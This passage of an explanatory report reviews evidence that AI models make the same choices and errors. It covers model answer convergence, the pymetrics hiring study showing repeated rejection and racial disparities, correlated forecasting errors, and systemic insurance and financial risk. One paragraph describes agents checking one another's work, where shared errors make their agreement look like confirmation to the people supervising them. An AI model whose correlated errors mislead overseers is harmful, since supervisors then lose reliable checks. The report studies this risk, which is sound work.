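But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Jiang and colleagues' averages for pairs of different models range from 0.71 to 0.82, so the lowest are no higher than the typical similarity between answers with different ideas.

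Schaeffer and colleagues also still found some convergence under their stricter comparison. In the original study, pairs of answers to one request exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. But that figure comes from repeated answers by a single model, so it is better evidence that each model repeats itself than that different companies' models agree.

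In one disputed example, models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues described two main groups of answers, one calling time a river and the other a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled answers from 43 of the original models, 90% used the river and 3% used weaving. That is more concentrated than two equal groups would be, but the river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Without human answers to compare, nobody can tell whether the models are less varied than the people whose writing they were trained on.

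*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided both problems by asking for single words, which either match or do not, and comparing the models' answers with people's. It gave 105 models from more than 20 developers the same 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. The models include recent ones such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80% of all answers. For trees it was "oak", with 95%. When American students did a similar exercise around 2004, 31% named the oak first. At those rates, three answers would all be "oak" about 86% of the time if they came from models, and about 3% if they came from students. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of 20 comparable categories. One exception was countries, because two thirds of the students named their own.

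The comparison is imperfect, since the students listed as many examples as they could and each model gave only one. But the students were a narrow group, and a broader one would probably have given more varied answers. Small or obscure models do not explain the result, since the answers from the 87 models by major developers were at least as concentrated as those from the full set.

Giving the same answer matters more when there is a reward for being different. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a disease. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others had to match an unseen partner or avoid matching one. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

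| Pair | Any valid answer | Told to match | Told to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

When told to differ, two different models gave the same answer about a quarter as often as they did without an incentive, but still more than twice as often as people told to differ. Two copies of the same model can differ only by choosing at random, because any fixed rule for finding an unusual answer leads both to the same one. Google's Gemma 3 27B randomized so badly that its copies still matched 93% of the time.

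Ballestero and colleagues also found that the pairs of models that agreed most without an incentive tended to agree most when told to differ. A company that wants its product to stand out would therefore do better to start from a model unlike its rival's than to tell its model to be original.

Similar answers from models do not necessarily lead to similar finished work. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, between 2019 and mid-2026. Many programs need an arbitrary starting number for their random choices, and programmers already liked 42 because of a joke in Douglas Adams's novel. When ChatGPT appeared, about 42% of the programs that set such a number used 42. That share had risen to 92% by May 2026.

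The wording of contestants' code also became more alike after ChatGPT's release, especially variable names and data-loading routines. Their approaches to the problem did not become more alike, at least on a measure designed to ignore wording. Burtch suggests that people still choose the method themselves but leave minor details to the AI, which handles them the same way for everyone.

The evidence about approaches is less clear when contests are compared. In contests where more of the code comments looked AI-written, approaches were slightly more alike, but the link was only about half as strong as for wording. Kaggle contestants also have an unusually strong reason to differ, because they are competing. People who also let an AI choose the method may produce more similar work.

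### Why unrelated models converge

Higher accuracy alone can make models share more of their wrong answers. Suppose half the questions on a test have one very tempting wrong option, and when two models both get such a question wrong, they choose the same option 80% of the time. The other half have three equally plausible wrong options, so the models' wrong answers match 33% of the time. Two weak models make half of their joint errors on each kind of question, so their wrong answers match 57% of the time overall. Two strong models rarely fail the second kind and make 90% of their joint errors on the first, so their wrong answers match 75% of the time.

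That increase is about as large as the one on HELM, and it can occur even if the models share no data. Mistakes in the tests have the same effect, because when the official answer to a question is wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to make the same error. But accuracy cannot explain the models' agreement on the oak, because any tree would have been a right answer.

Shared training data is a more plausible explanation for such choices. Parikh took several open base models, which had not had any post-training, and compared the probabilities each assigned to about six popular answers per category. Each base model gave the highest probability to the 105 models' most common answer in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. The shared preferences therefore exist before post-training.

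Word frequency in text does not fully explain the models' shared answers. Of the words the models gave in each category, their top answer was the one most common in text in only 14 of the 96 categories. If the models had chosen words in proportion to how common they are in text, the top answer would have made up 12% of answers on average instead of 63%.

Later training, or post-training, makes models act on these preferences much more consistently. One open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, gave the most popular answer 23% of the time as a base model and 54% of the time after fine-tuning on example conversations. Further training stages barely changed this. Part of the increase comes from the model learning to answer the question at all. But *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026), a review of earlier work, also reports that post-training is the cause studies have most consistently identified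 for the loss of variety. It adds that some of this loss is desirable, since an assistant should be less toxic and more accurate than its base model.

Models from different companies may also become similar because companies train them on text generated by one another's models. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may explain the similarities they found, but the companies don't disclose enough about their training to confirm it.

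Parikh found that the 105 models, when asked to pick any word at all, chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Fine-tuning data may be one reason. The OLMo base model never chose the word in 199 attempts, but after fine-tuning it did so 14% of the time. The fine-tuning data included records of an artificial tool that returned random words, most often "serendipity". This does not prove that the model learned its answer from those records, and two smaller models with similar training never chose the word.

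Common benchmarks could have a similar effect, because companies that judge their models by the same tests have reason to improve the same skills and neglect the same gaps. GPT-5 scored 86% on a standard set of difficult science questions, but the best model in each field scored only 60% to 75% on the research problems that Song and colleagues set. The scores could be lower because companies concentrated on the standard tests, or because research problems are harder for any model. Leaked test questions are a less likely cause of shared errors, since a model that had memorised the official answers would be marked right.

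None of these studies isolates one cause from the others, so how much each contributes is unknown. But companies can change how much their models' answers resemble those of other models. DeepSeek built v3-0324 and v3.2 from the same original base. In Parikh's census, v3-0324 gave fairly conventional answers, while v3.2 was the third most unusual of the 105 models. On average, v3.2's answers were about a third as likely as v3-0324's to appear among the other models' answers. Much of the difference came from v3.2 choosing from a wider range of possible answers, and the difference shrank when Parikh set both models to give only their most probable answer.

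## What has been found in a deployed hiring system?

The best evidence about real applicants comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, in which Rishi Bommasani, Sarah Bana, Kathleen Creel, Dan Jurafsky and Percy Liang used four years of records from the vendor pymetrics to follow individual people across applications. The same people failed the screening repeatedly, more often than they would have if the decisions for each position had been independent. For many positions, the system also recommended Black and Asian applicants at much lower rates than other groups.

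### How pymetrics screened applicants

Applicants to a pymetrics client play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as altruism, processing speed and willingness to take risks. Software turns their play into a long list of features. Twelve of the games are the same for every position.

For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from a random selection of profiles in pymetrics's database. The classifier gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. Pymetrics therefore favors applicants who play its games like the current staff, but they may not be the people who would do the job best.

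The game features are a shared representation, and each client's classifier is a separate predictor trained on it. This arrangement resembles products that keep a foundation model frozen and train only a predictor, although no foundation model is involved. The clients also share some training data, since the random profiles all come from one database. Pymetrics stores each person's features and reuses them if that person applies to another client within 330 days.

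Some employers also shared a classifier. Forty-two models served more than one employer, and an applicant to two employers with the same model got the same score from both. Very few people applied to two such employers, however. Usually, different classifiers scored the same record of play. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, incorrectly describes applicants as getting the same score whenever two companies both use pymetrics.

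### What the records contain

The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. About half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion, and the jobs ranged from warehouse work to investment analysis. Pymetrics supplied the data but could not veto the findings.

The average position attracted 2,404 applications, and pymetrics did not recommend 41.8% of applicants. The researchers count the lack of a recommendation as a rejection because few employers could read so many applications by hand. But they could not see what the employers did next. They cite a study of hiring with fewer applicants, in which 18% to 31% of people in the bottom half of a ranking still made the shortlist. If pymetrics's clients had shortlisted applicants it did not recommend at similar rates, more than half of the people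 with four negative results would have reached at least one shortlist.

### People with no recommendation from any position

Since 84% of the applicants applied only once, the evidence on repeated rejection comes from the other 534,180. Of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. Of the 522 who applied to ten, 4% received none, or only about 21 people.

The researchers compared these rates with the rates that independent decisions would produce, using each position's own rejection rate. The observed rates were significantly above this baseline for every number of applications.

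The paper reports average rejection rates between about 42% and 50%, which allow an estimate of the gap's size. If decisions were independent, 3% to 6% of people would have no recommendation after four applications, and at most 0.1% after ten. Each further application would cut that share by at least half. The observed share fell by only about 14% per application between four and ten applications.

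### The comparison with invented résumés

The researchers checked whether this pattern also occurs without a common vendor by reanalysing the study in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large American companies. In that study, a callback from the employer counted as a success.

| Positions applied to | No recommendation, pymetrics | Rough rate if independent | No callback, résumé study | Rate if independent |
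|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 3–6% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 4% | 0.1% or less | 3.2% | 6.4% |

In the résumé study, the observed rates were sometimes above and sometimes below those expected under independence, and the difference was not significant in a test across all numbers of applications (*p* = 0.69).

After four applications, the invented applicants were almost three times as likely as the pymetrics applicants to have had no success, even though their outcomes were independent. This was because the companies called back only about a quarter of them. But their chances of at least one success improved faster as they applied to more places.

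The researchers suggest that the excess rejection may be specific to having one vendor assess everyone. The résumé study only weakly supports this, because Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants vary in appeal.

The invented applicants also varied somewhat from one application to the next. Kline and colleagues generally did not send an identical résumé to several positions, so the researchers grouped résumés that shared a name and traits such as race, gender and club memberships, and treated each group as one person. If employers all preferred some other detail, it might have differed among the résumés in a group, and the shared preference might not have shown up in that person's results.

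The two datasets also differ in scope. The résumé study covered entry-level jobs in the United States, while pymetrics screened people around the world for jobs up to director level. Some of the 108 companies probably used screening software too. A better comparison would follow the same real applicants through employers that use different vendors.

### Would other applications have succeeded?

People who fail repeatedly may be applying for the wrong jobs. The researchers could test this because a pymetrics model always gives the same score for the same gameplay. They picked 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run all its applicable models on them, which produced results for 939 people and 495 models.

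All 939 applicants in the sample received some recommendations, and the least successful received 52, from about 11% of the models. Total exclusion is therefore rare if it happens at all, but the sample is too small to rule it out. If 0.3% of all applicants, or about 10,000 people, received no recommendations, a sample of 939 would still have a 6% chance of including none of them.

Since nobody applies for 495 kinds of job, the researchers also simulated a narrower search. For each person, they listed the models that person had faced, plus every model that shared at least one applicant with any of them. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They drew models at random from each list. The share of people with no recommendation first fell below 0.1% at 25 models, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

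Even these lists overstate people's opportunities. The simulation links a warehouse and a bank if just one person applied to both, so it counts recommendations for jobs that people may not have wanted or been qualified for. And a recommendation only means that an application reaches a recruiter.

### What else could explain the excess?

Differences between applicants could account for much of the excess. Suppose a quarter of applicants have a 75% chance of rejection at each position, half have a 50% chance and a quarter have a 25% chance, and decisions are otherwise independent. Then 11% of people would receive no recommendation after four applications and 1.5% after ten, compared with 6% and 0.1% under the usual baseline. Differences of this size would explain the whole excess at four applications and about a third of it at ten.

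However, the applicants with a 75% chance of rejection could be people who would do the jobs badly, or people whose gameplay leads the classifiers to underestimate them. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart because they had no independent measure of the applicants' quality or of how well the models predict job performance. For the same reason, they could not test Kleinberg and Raghavan's prediction that sharing an algorithm can leave employers with worse hires.

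Reusing the games could also let one error affect many applications. If a person plays while ill or on a bad connection, every client they apply to over the next 330 days uses that performance. Separate tests would give them a new chance each time. If reuse has a noticeable effect of this kind, a person's results should be more alike within one 330-day period than before and after they replay the games. The paper does not report that comparison.

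Applicants' choice of jobs explains less of the excess. The baseline allows for some positions being more selective, but not for a person who applies only for one type of work that suits them badly. Such a person might be rejected four times for the same mismatch. But the excess persisted when the simulation drew from a much wider range of jobs, so narrow searches cannot be the whole explanation.

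The count of rejections also includes repeated rejections by the same employer. The 1,746 positions used only 555 models, and few of those models served more than one employer, so much of the sharing must have been within companies. Someone who applied for three roles at the same bank may have received the same score three times. That would raise the rate of repeated rejection even if no two employers shared a vendor, and the published rates do not separate repeated rejections by one employer from rejections by different employers.

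Finally, successful applicants may find a job and stop applying, which would raise the share of unsuccessful people among those with many applications. This effect is probably small. If every position independently rejected half its applicants, and one in five recommendations led the applicant to stop applying, the share of people with no recommendation would rise from 6% to about 8% among those with four applications, and from 0.1% to about 0.2% among those with ten. People who give up after several rejections would lower these shares.

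Bana told Smith that the paper contains no causal evidence. It shows that failures cluster on the same people within one vendor's system, but not how many of those people would have done better if each employer had used its own test.

### Racial differences that pooled figures hid

American regulators use the four-fifths rule to identify hiring practices that deserve scrutiny. A position shows adverse impact if its selection rate for one group is less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group and the difference is statistically significant.

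Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled applications to many positions and found no such gap. The new study also finds none in its pooled records, where pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, which gives a different result.

| Group | Recommended overall | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
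|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 | 0.82% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 6 of 748 | 1.56% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 | 14.74% |
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 | 25.87% |

Pooling positions can hide the problem. Suppose the system recommends 30 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants for one position, a ratio of 0.6. For another, it recommends 70 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white applicants. Across both positions, it recommends 50% of Black applicants and 55% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.91, which passes the test. Recommending other people for the second position does not help those rejected for the first.

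The 25.87% is a share of applications, whereas 30.70% of Black applicants and 18.53% of Asian applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact against their group. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, mistakenly gives the shares of applications as shares of applicants. If the system had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most-recommended group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward.

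Chance is unlikely to explain the pattern. The researchers adjusted for the number of positions they tested, which reduced the number of positions flagged for Black applicants from 136 to 82. The same method flagged almost no positions for white applicants. Missing data are a bigger limitation. Only 40% of applicants stated their race, and the analysis leaves out positions where fewer than 30 did.

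The games do not collect names or race, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model. Bana guessed in the interview with Smith that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. For example, one game measures appetite for risk by having people pop balloons, and a person living in poverty may treat risk differently from someone who has never gone hungry. She added that the models learn from each employer's existing staff, who may not be very diverse. Jurafsky said in a Stanford University article (2026) that the cause is not yet known.

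Adverse impact can prompt an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. It is also a separate finding from repeated rejection, because a single employer's biased test could produce the same disparity. However, a common vendor can spread that disparity to many employers at once.

### The vendor's response

Harver now owns pymetrics, which was acquired in August 2022. Harver did not respond to requests for comment from Fortune, which published Lichtenberg's article, or from the Financial Times for *AI tools lead to ‘clear racial disparities’ in job hiring*. Marketplace reports in *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds* that it could not reach pymetrics.

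The company had defended its fairness in other documents. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* tells applicants that an independent auditor, BABL AI, checks the tool every year under a New York City law, and that this ensures legal compliance. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) came out three years before the study, so it does not address the study's findings. The city's guidance also appears to let auditors combine data from different positions and employers, which could hide the disparities that the study found.

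### Screening by language models

Many employers now use language models to read résumés, and this screening may produce different patterns from a game-based test. The available studies of it are experiments, not records of how employers' systems treated real applicants.

In *Monocultural Biases* (2026), Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona tested ten open models from different developers, each as a base model and after post-training. The models chose between two invented candidates for the same vacancy. A candidate counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. The base models systemically excluded 5.6% of candidates, and the post-trained models excluded 17.3%.

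The 17.3% figure would have been about 1% if the models had chosen between candidates independently, and about 50% if they had always agreed, since one member of each pair must lose. But a candidate in this test loses to the same rival ten times, whereas a real applicant faces different rivals for different jobs. The figure therefore measures agreement between models and does not estimate how many people would fail to find work.

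Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications. After post-training, the models' choices depended more on how well a candidate's skills and experience matched the vacancy. They also became less favourable towards older candidates. The exclusion rate was 20.1% for candidates whose graduation dates implied they were 45 or older, and 14.5% for those who appeared 35 or younger. The models tended to favour Black candidates, so the racial disparities at pymetrics do not simply carry over to language models.

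Models can agree without judging well. Castleman (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found that many models could not consistently pick the better-qualified candidate. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), all four models tested chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it appeared second, and two of them chose it less than half the time when it appeared first. This shared flaw would shut the same person out everywhere only if their résumé kept appearing first.

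In July 2026, Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reported tests of two recruitment platforms in which the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. Unlike a pymetrics model, an inconsistent tool may give a rejected person another chance, but only because the first score was partly random.

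## What is lost when many models are wrong at once?

When models make the same mistakes, an applicant whom one employer rejects is less likely to find another that judges differently. Averaging the models' estimates is also less useful, and their agreement is a weaker reason to trust an answer. If many businesses depend on those models, a single flaw can cause losses at all of them at once.

### The value of a second opinion

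Suppose a bank estimates what share of its loans will default next year by averaging the estimates of several models. Each model is right on average but typically misses by 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, averaging partly cancels them because some estimates are too high and others too low, but it does not cancel errors that the models share.

Let each of *n* estimates have an error variance σ² (the average squared error, here 2² = 4), and let ρ be the correlation between any two models' errors. The sum of the errors has variance *n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ², where the first term comes from the individual errors and the second from the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

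σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

Only the second part shrinks as the bank adds models. With ρ = 0.5, the average of five models has a variance of 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, so it typically misses by about 1.5 points. The average of five independent models would typically miss by about 0.9 points, while the average of correlated models would typically miss by more than 1.4 points, however many the bank used.

The formula also implies that *n* correlated models do as well as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. The last row of the table uses the average correlation that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured between three language models' forecasts.

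| Correlation between errors | 2 models | 3 models | 5 models | 10 models | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

A less accurate adviser can therefore be the better addition. If the bank adds a second, equally accurate model whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 with the first model's, the average of the two still typically misses by 1.9 points. If it instead adds an independent adviser who typically misses by 2.5 points, the average misses by only 1.6.

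### When agreement misleads

Correlated errors also make agreement less informative. Suppose three models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, all three are right 72.9% of the time and all three are wrong 0.1% of the time, so about one in 730 unanimous answers is wrong.

Now suppose that the models always give the same answer on a random half of the questions, and that this answer is still right 90% of the time. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.5, and about one in 17 unanimous answers is wrong. The models also agree on 87% of questions instead of 73%, so a user who judged them by how often they agreed would think they had become more reliable.

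Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* applies this argument to companies that have several AI agents check one another's work. If all the agents make the same error, their agreement looks like confirmation to the people supervising them. Gradient Institute writes that this danger was largely theoretical in mid-2025 and cites later evidence that language models often give the same wrong answers. That evidence comes from benchmark tests, so it does not show how much harm such checks have failed to prevent in practice.

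### Forecasts from three language models

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old, for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The questions came from the forecasting website Metaculus. The average correlation of 0.77 hardly changed when Spiro left out the 27% of questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

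Spiro concludes that the three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. The formula above gives 1.2 for three models, and 1.3 is the most that any number of models with that correlation could reach.

The correlation does not prove that the models share misconceptions. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Every model's error on a question therefore includes the same outcome, which alone makes the errors correlate. If two forecasters ignored the questions and picked independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 40% of the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.24/(0.24 + 0.04), or 0.86.

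The measured correlation still belongs in the formula, because averaging forecasts cannot remove uncertainty about the outcome. But it is weak evidence about why the models err together. Spiro also compares it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, which is fair only if the human figures also come from yes-or-no questions.

All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of a common flaw. Averaging their predictions leaves a bias of 11 points.

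Averaging the three models' forecasts would still have helped a little. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Claude scored best of the three, at 0.161, and Spiro's figures imply that the averaged forecast would have scored about 0.15. The combined forecast of Metaculus users scored 0.084, although they could follow the news while the models received only the question and some background.

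Similar models can still add something to human judgement. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that language models' forecasts contain information that market prices lack. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), people and AI traders bet on whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. In most fields, mixed markets were at least as accurate as AI-only markets, but in some fields people did best on their own.

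### Do the errors spread to people?

People who consult the same models before making a forecast may adopt the models' errors. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the community's last forecast before 1 November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023.

The community had moved toward the models' forecasts, but it would also have done so if it was just learning more about the events. After Spiro controlled for the actual outcomes, little movement toward the models remained. For every 10-percentage-point gap between the models' forecast and the community's earlier one, the community moved an estimated 0.2 points toward the models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 0.7.

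This result does little to rule out an effect. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. The later forecasts could also have been made as early as two months after ChatGPT's launch, before forecasters had much time to start relying on it. And Metaculus attracts experienced forecasters, who are probably less likely than most people to defer to a chatbot.

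Some of the bias may also have passed from people to models. Before ChatGPT, the community's bias already varied by topic in much the same way as the models' bias, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of an event by about 25 percentage points. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing, which would make people a less independent check on models than they might seem.

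The match disappeared in later questions, but both findings are fragile. The technology figure for people rests on 16 questions, and one topic had only six later questions. People and models also forecast many of the same events, so if unusually few of those events happened, both would have looked biased in the same way.

### Losses that arrive together

The variance formula also applies to insurance, which works because customers usually have losses at different times. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 business customers, and the correlation between any two customers' losses is 0.01. Its average loss per customer then varies as much as if it had only 99 customers with independent losses. The expected claims are the same as they would be without the correlation, but a very bad year is much more likely, and signing up more customers barely reduces that risk.

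On 23 November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a report on how AI could cause such losses. The university's announcement, *AI Resilience* (University of St. Gallen, 2026), warns that seemingly independent AI systems can share weaknesses, so failures could spread across whole industries.

*Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes the Zurich report's two mechanisms. Concentration means many organisations depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. Correlation means separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, architecture or decision logic, even without a common supplier.

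Using two suppliers protects a company against concentration if they don't depend on the same underlying model, but it does little to protect against correlation. Correlation is also harder to notice than an outage, which stops work immediately. Similar bad decisions may come to light only when complaints, insurance claims or lawsuits accumulate at separate companies.

The report is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. It sorts risks into four zones according to how well people understand them and how far losses could spread. The zones range from limited, understandable losses that existing insurance can in principle cover to systemic losses whose causes and scale are very hard to determine in advance. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) notes that the framework is conceptual and gives no probabilities of failure. The study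 also doesn't measure how often systemic AI failures happen or what they cost, according to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026).

The report cites one real event, the global IT outage of 2024, in which a faulty update to cybersecurity software disabled about 8.5 million devices. The outage is a good example of concentration because it shows how much disruption one defect in a widely used product can cause. But the defect was not in an AI model, and the outage is no evidence that separately built AI models will fail together. The evidence for that comes from studies, such as those of commercial prediction services and pymetrics, that counted coinciding failures but did not estimate the resulting harm.

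Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, face the same problem on a larger scale. Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, reports the reinsurance broker's warning that flaws in widely used models could cause simultaneous losses across industries and countries. Gallagher Re and Zurich both know a great deal about accumulating losses, but also have a commercial interest in the subject.

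Zurich's report suggests watching for higher premiums, lower coverage limits and new exclusions as early signs that AI risks are becoming unmanageable. New exclusions were not yet widespread in August 2026. Cueto notes that insurers including QBE, MSIG and Beazley were then mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies applied to AI, rather than adding exclusions.

### Common models in finance

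When many banks lose money at the same time, the damage can reach people who have never dealt with any of them. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes how AI might contribute to such losses, in the view of the committee that monitors threats to Britain's financial system as a whole.

The committee worries that a weakness common to widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk and misprice credit. Suppose five banks' models all underestimate how many restaurants will default. The banks lend to restaurants too cheaply, lose money in the same recession and then all cut back their lending. If only one bank had made the mistake, creditworthy restaurants could still have borrowed from the other four.

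The committee fears that firms using advanced AI could take increasingly similar positions in financial markets and react alike under stress, which would amplify a shock. It also warns that many firms could lose a vital service at once if they rely on a few AI suppliers and cannot quickly switch.

These dangers can arise even if every firm manages its own risks well, because a firm may lack the information or the incentive to consider what happens when its rivals behave the same way. Employers in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model also fail to consider this, although the loss in that model occurs without any shock.

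In April 2025, much of this was still a future risk. The use of AI to manage credit risk was at an early stage overall, and autonomous AI trading did not yet appear to be widespread. Insurers, however, already widely used AI models to support pricing and underwriting. The Bank of England also cited an International Monetary Fund report finding that more than half of the patents filed by high-frequency and algorithmic trading firms now relate to AI. These filings show that the firms are investing in AI, but not whether their models trade alike.

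In 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank was using scenario analysis and simulations to test AI risks to the financial system (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). Work with other countries' authorities would focus on "herding" by AI agents, which could make sell-offs worse. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a June workshop on how shared technical dependencies might create common points of failure across firms.

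The Bank also has other AI risks to consider. AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* summarises a later warning that stressed cyberattacks, operational weaknesses and the high share prices of AI companies. None of these warnings and preparations includes an estimate of the harm common models have already caused.

### How a market can undo a common choice

The damage from a common choice depends partly on how the market reacts to it. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market in which 50 shippers used language models to choose among 20 haulage companies (carriers) every day for 30 days. Each shipper's model ranked three carriers, and the load went to the first one with room. Carriers that received more requests than they could handle raised their prices.

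On the first day, the three most popular carriers received an average of 79% of first choices. In each market, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had the same favourite. By the end of the month, the top three's share had fallen to 42%, compared with 18% if shippers had chosen at random.

The favourite lost its lead because it filled up and had to turn loads away, which gave work to other carriers, including newcomers with no customer ratings. When the researchers made prices respond more slowly, the favourite's share fell more slowly but ended at about the same level.

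This correction raised the average price shippers paid from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit of freight and halved their gains. Delivery of each unit was worth 1.2 to them.

When every shipper could see all 20 carriers and ranked them by the same fixed formula, they found carriers for only 23% of loads, compared with about 90% when they used language models. One likely reason is that the language models were instructed to favour different things, such as low cost or reliability.

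Dividing the shippers among the three companies' models had no clear effect. The top three carriers ended with 41% of first choices, compared with 46% in a larger set of runs with one company's model. But there were only five runs with divided shippers, too few to rule out a modest benefit. Telling the models how much room each carrier had left lowered the top three carriers' share to 29% and doubled the shippers' gains.

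These simulation results reflect the effects of crowding, not of choosing bad carriers. A carrier's reliability affected its ratings but not whether it delivered, so shippers who agreed on an unreliable carrier lost nothing from its unreliability.

The freight market also limited herding, since a popular carrier became full and expensive. Financial markets can lack such a limit. If many funds sell an asset because their models agree, its price falls, and that fall may trigger sales by other models. The Bank of England is trying to simulate this kind of herding.

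## Is it unfair to be judged by the same algorithm everywhere?

An applicant whom every employer rejects may call the system unfair, even if it costs the economy nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether that complaint is stronger when the employers share an algorithm.

To test these arguments, suppose 100 equally good people apply to ten firms with nine vacancies each. The firms hire in turn, and applicants accept the first offer they get, so 90 people find work and ten do not. The firms could all rank the applicants by one shared rule, or each could use its own. Since the applicants are equally good, any ranking is arbitrary.

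### When an arbitrary rule becomes a wrong

Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that an arbitrary rule wrongs nobody when a single firm uses it. An employer might, for instance, interview only people who wear purple shoelaces. The most plausible reason to call this rule arbitrary is that it serves the employer's aims badly, but the employer has no duty to applicants to pursue those aims efficiently. Applicants would need some other ground for complaint, such as racial discrimination or a broken promise about the hiring criteria.

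The same rule becomes a moral problem when a whole sector uses it. Suppose the few graduates of one college in a lender's records all happened to default, and a model trained on those records learns to reject everyone who went there. The graduates can borrow elsewhere if only one lender uses the model, but they cannot borrow at all if every lender uses it or trains its own model on the same records.

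Creel and Hellman hold that excluding someone from so much of an important area of life requires a justification. An accurate rule has one, because it helps the firms that use it, but this may not be enough when the exclusion is severe. The exclusion itself is therefore the wrong, and arbitrariness matters only because an arbitrary rule has no justification for it.

People can object to a rule even when it is applied consistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, that others were treated better, from non-comparative complaints, that people got less than they were due. A rule that rejects all of a college's graduates treats them alike, but each of them can still make a non-comparative complaint.

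The people excluded by a shared algorithm need not belong to a disadvantaged group. *Ethics of Algorithmic Monoculture and Systemic Exclusion* (Creel, 2025) asks whether the unfairness depends on a link with bias. In an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel argues that the harm cannot be reduced to discrimination. Her argument relies on contractualism, the theory that an arrangement is wrong if someone could reasonably reject it. On this view, the people excluded could reasonably reject a shared algorithm if a workable, cheap alternative would reduce exclusion rather than move it to others.

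### Hierarchies and bottlenecks

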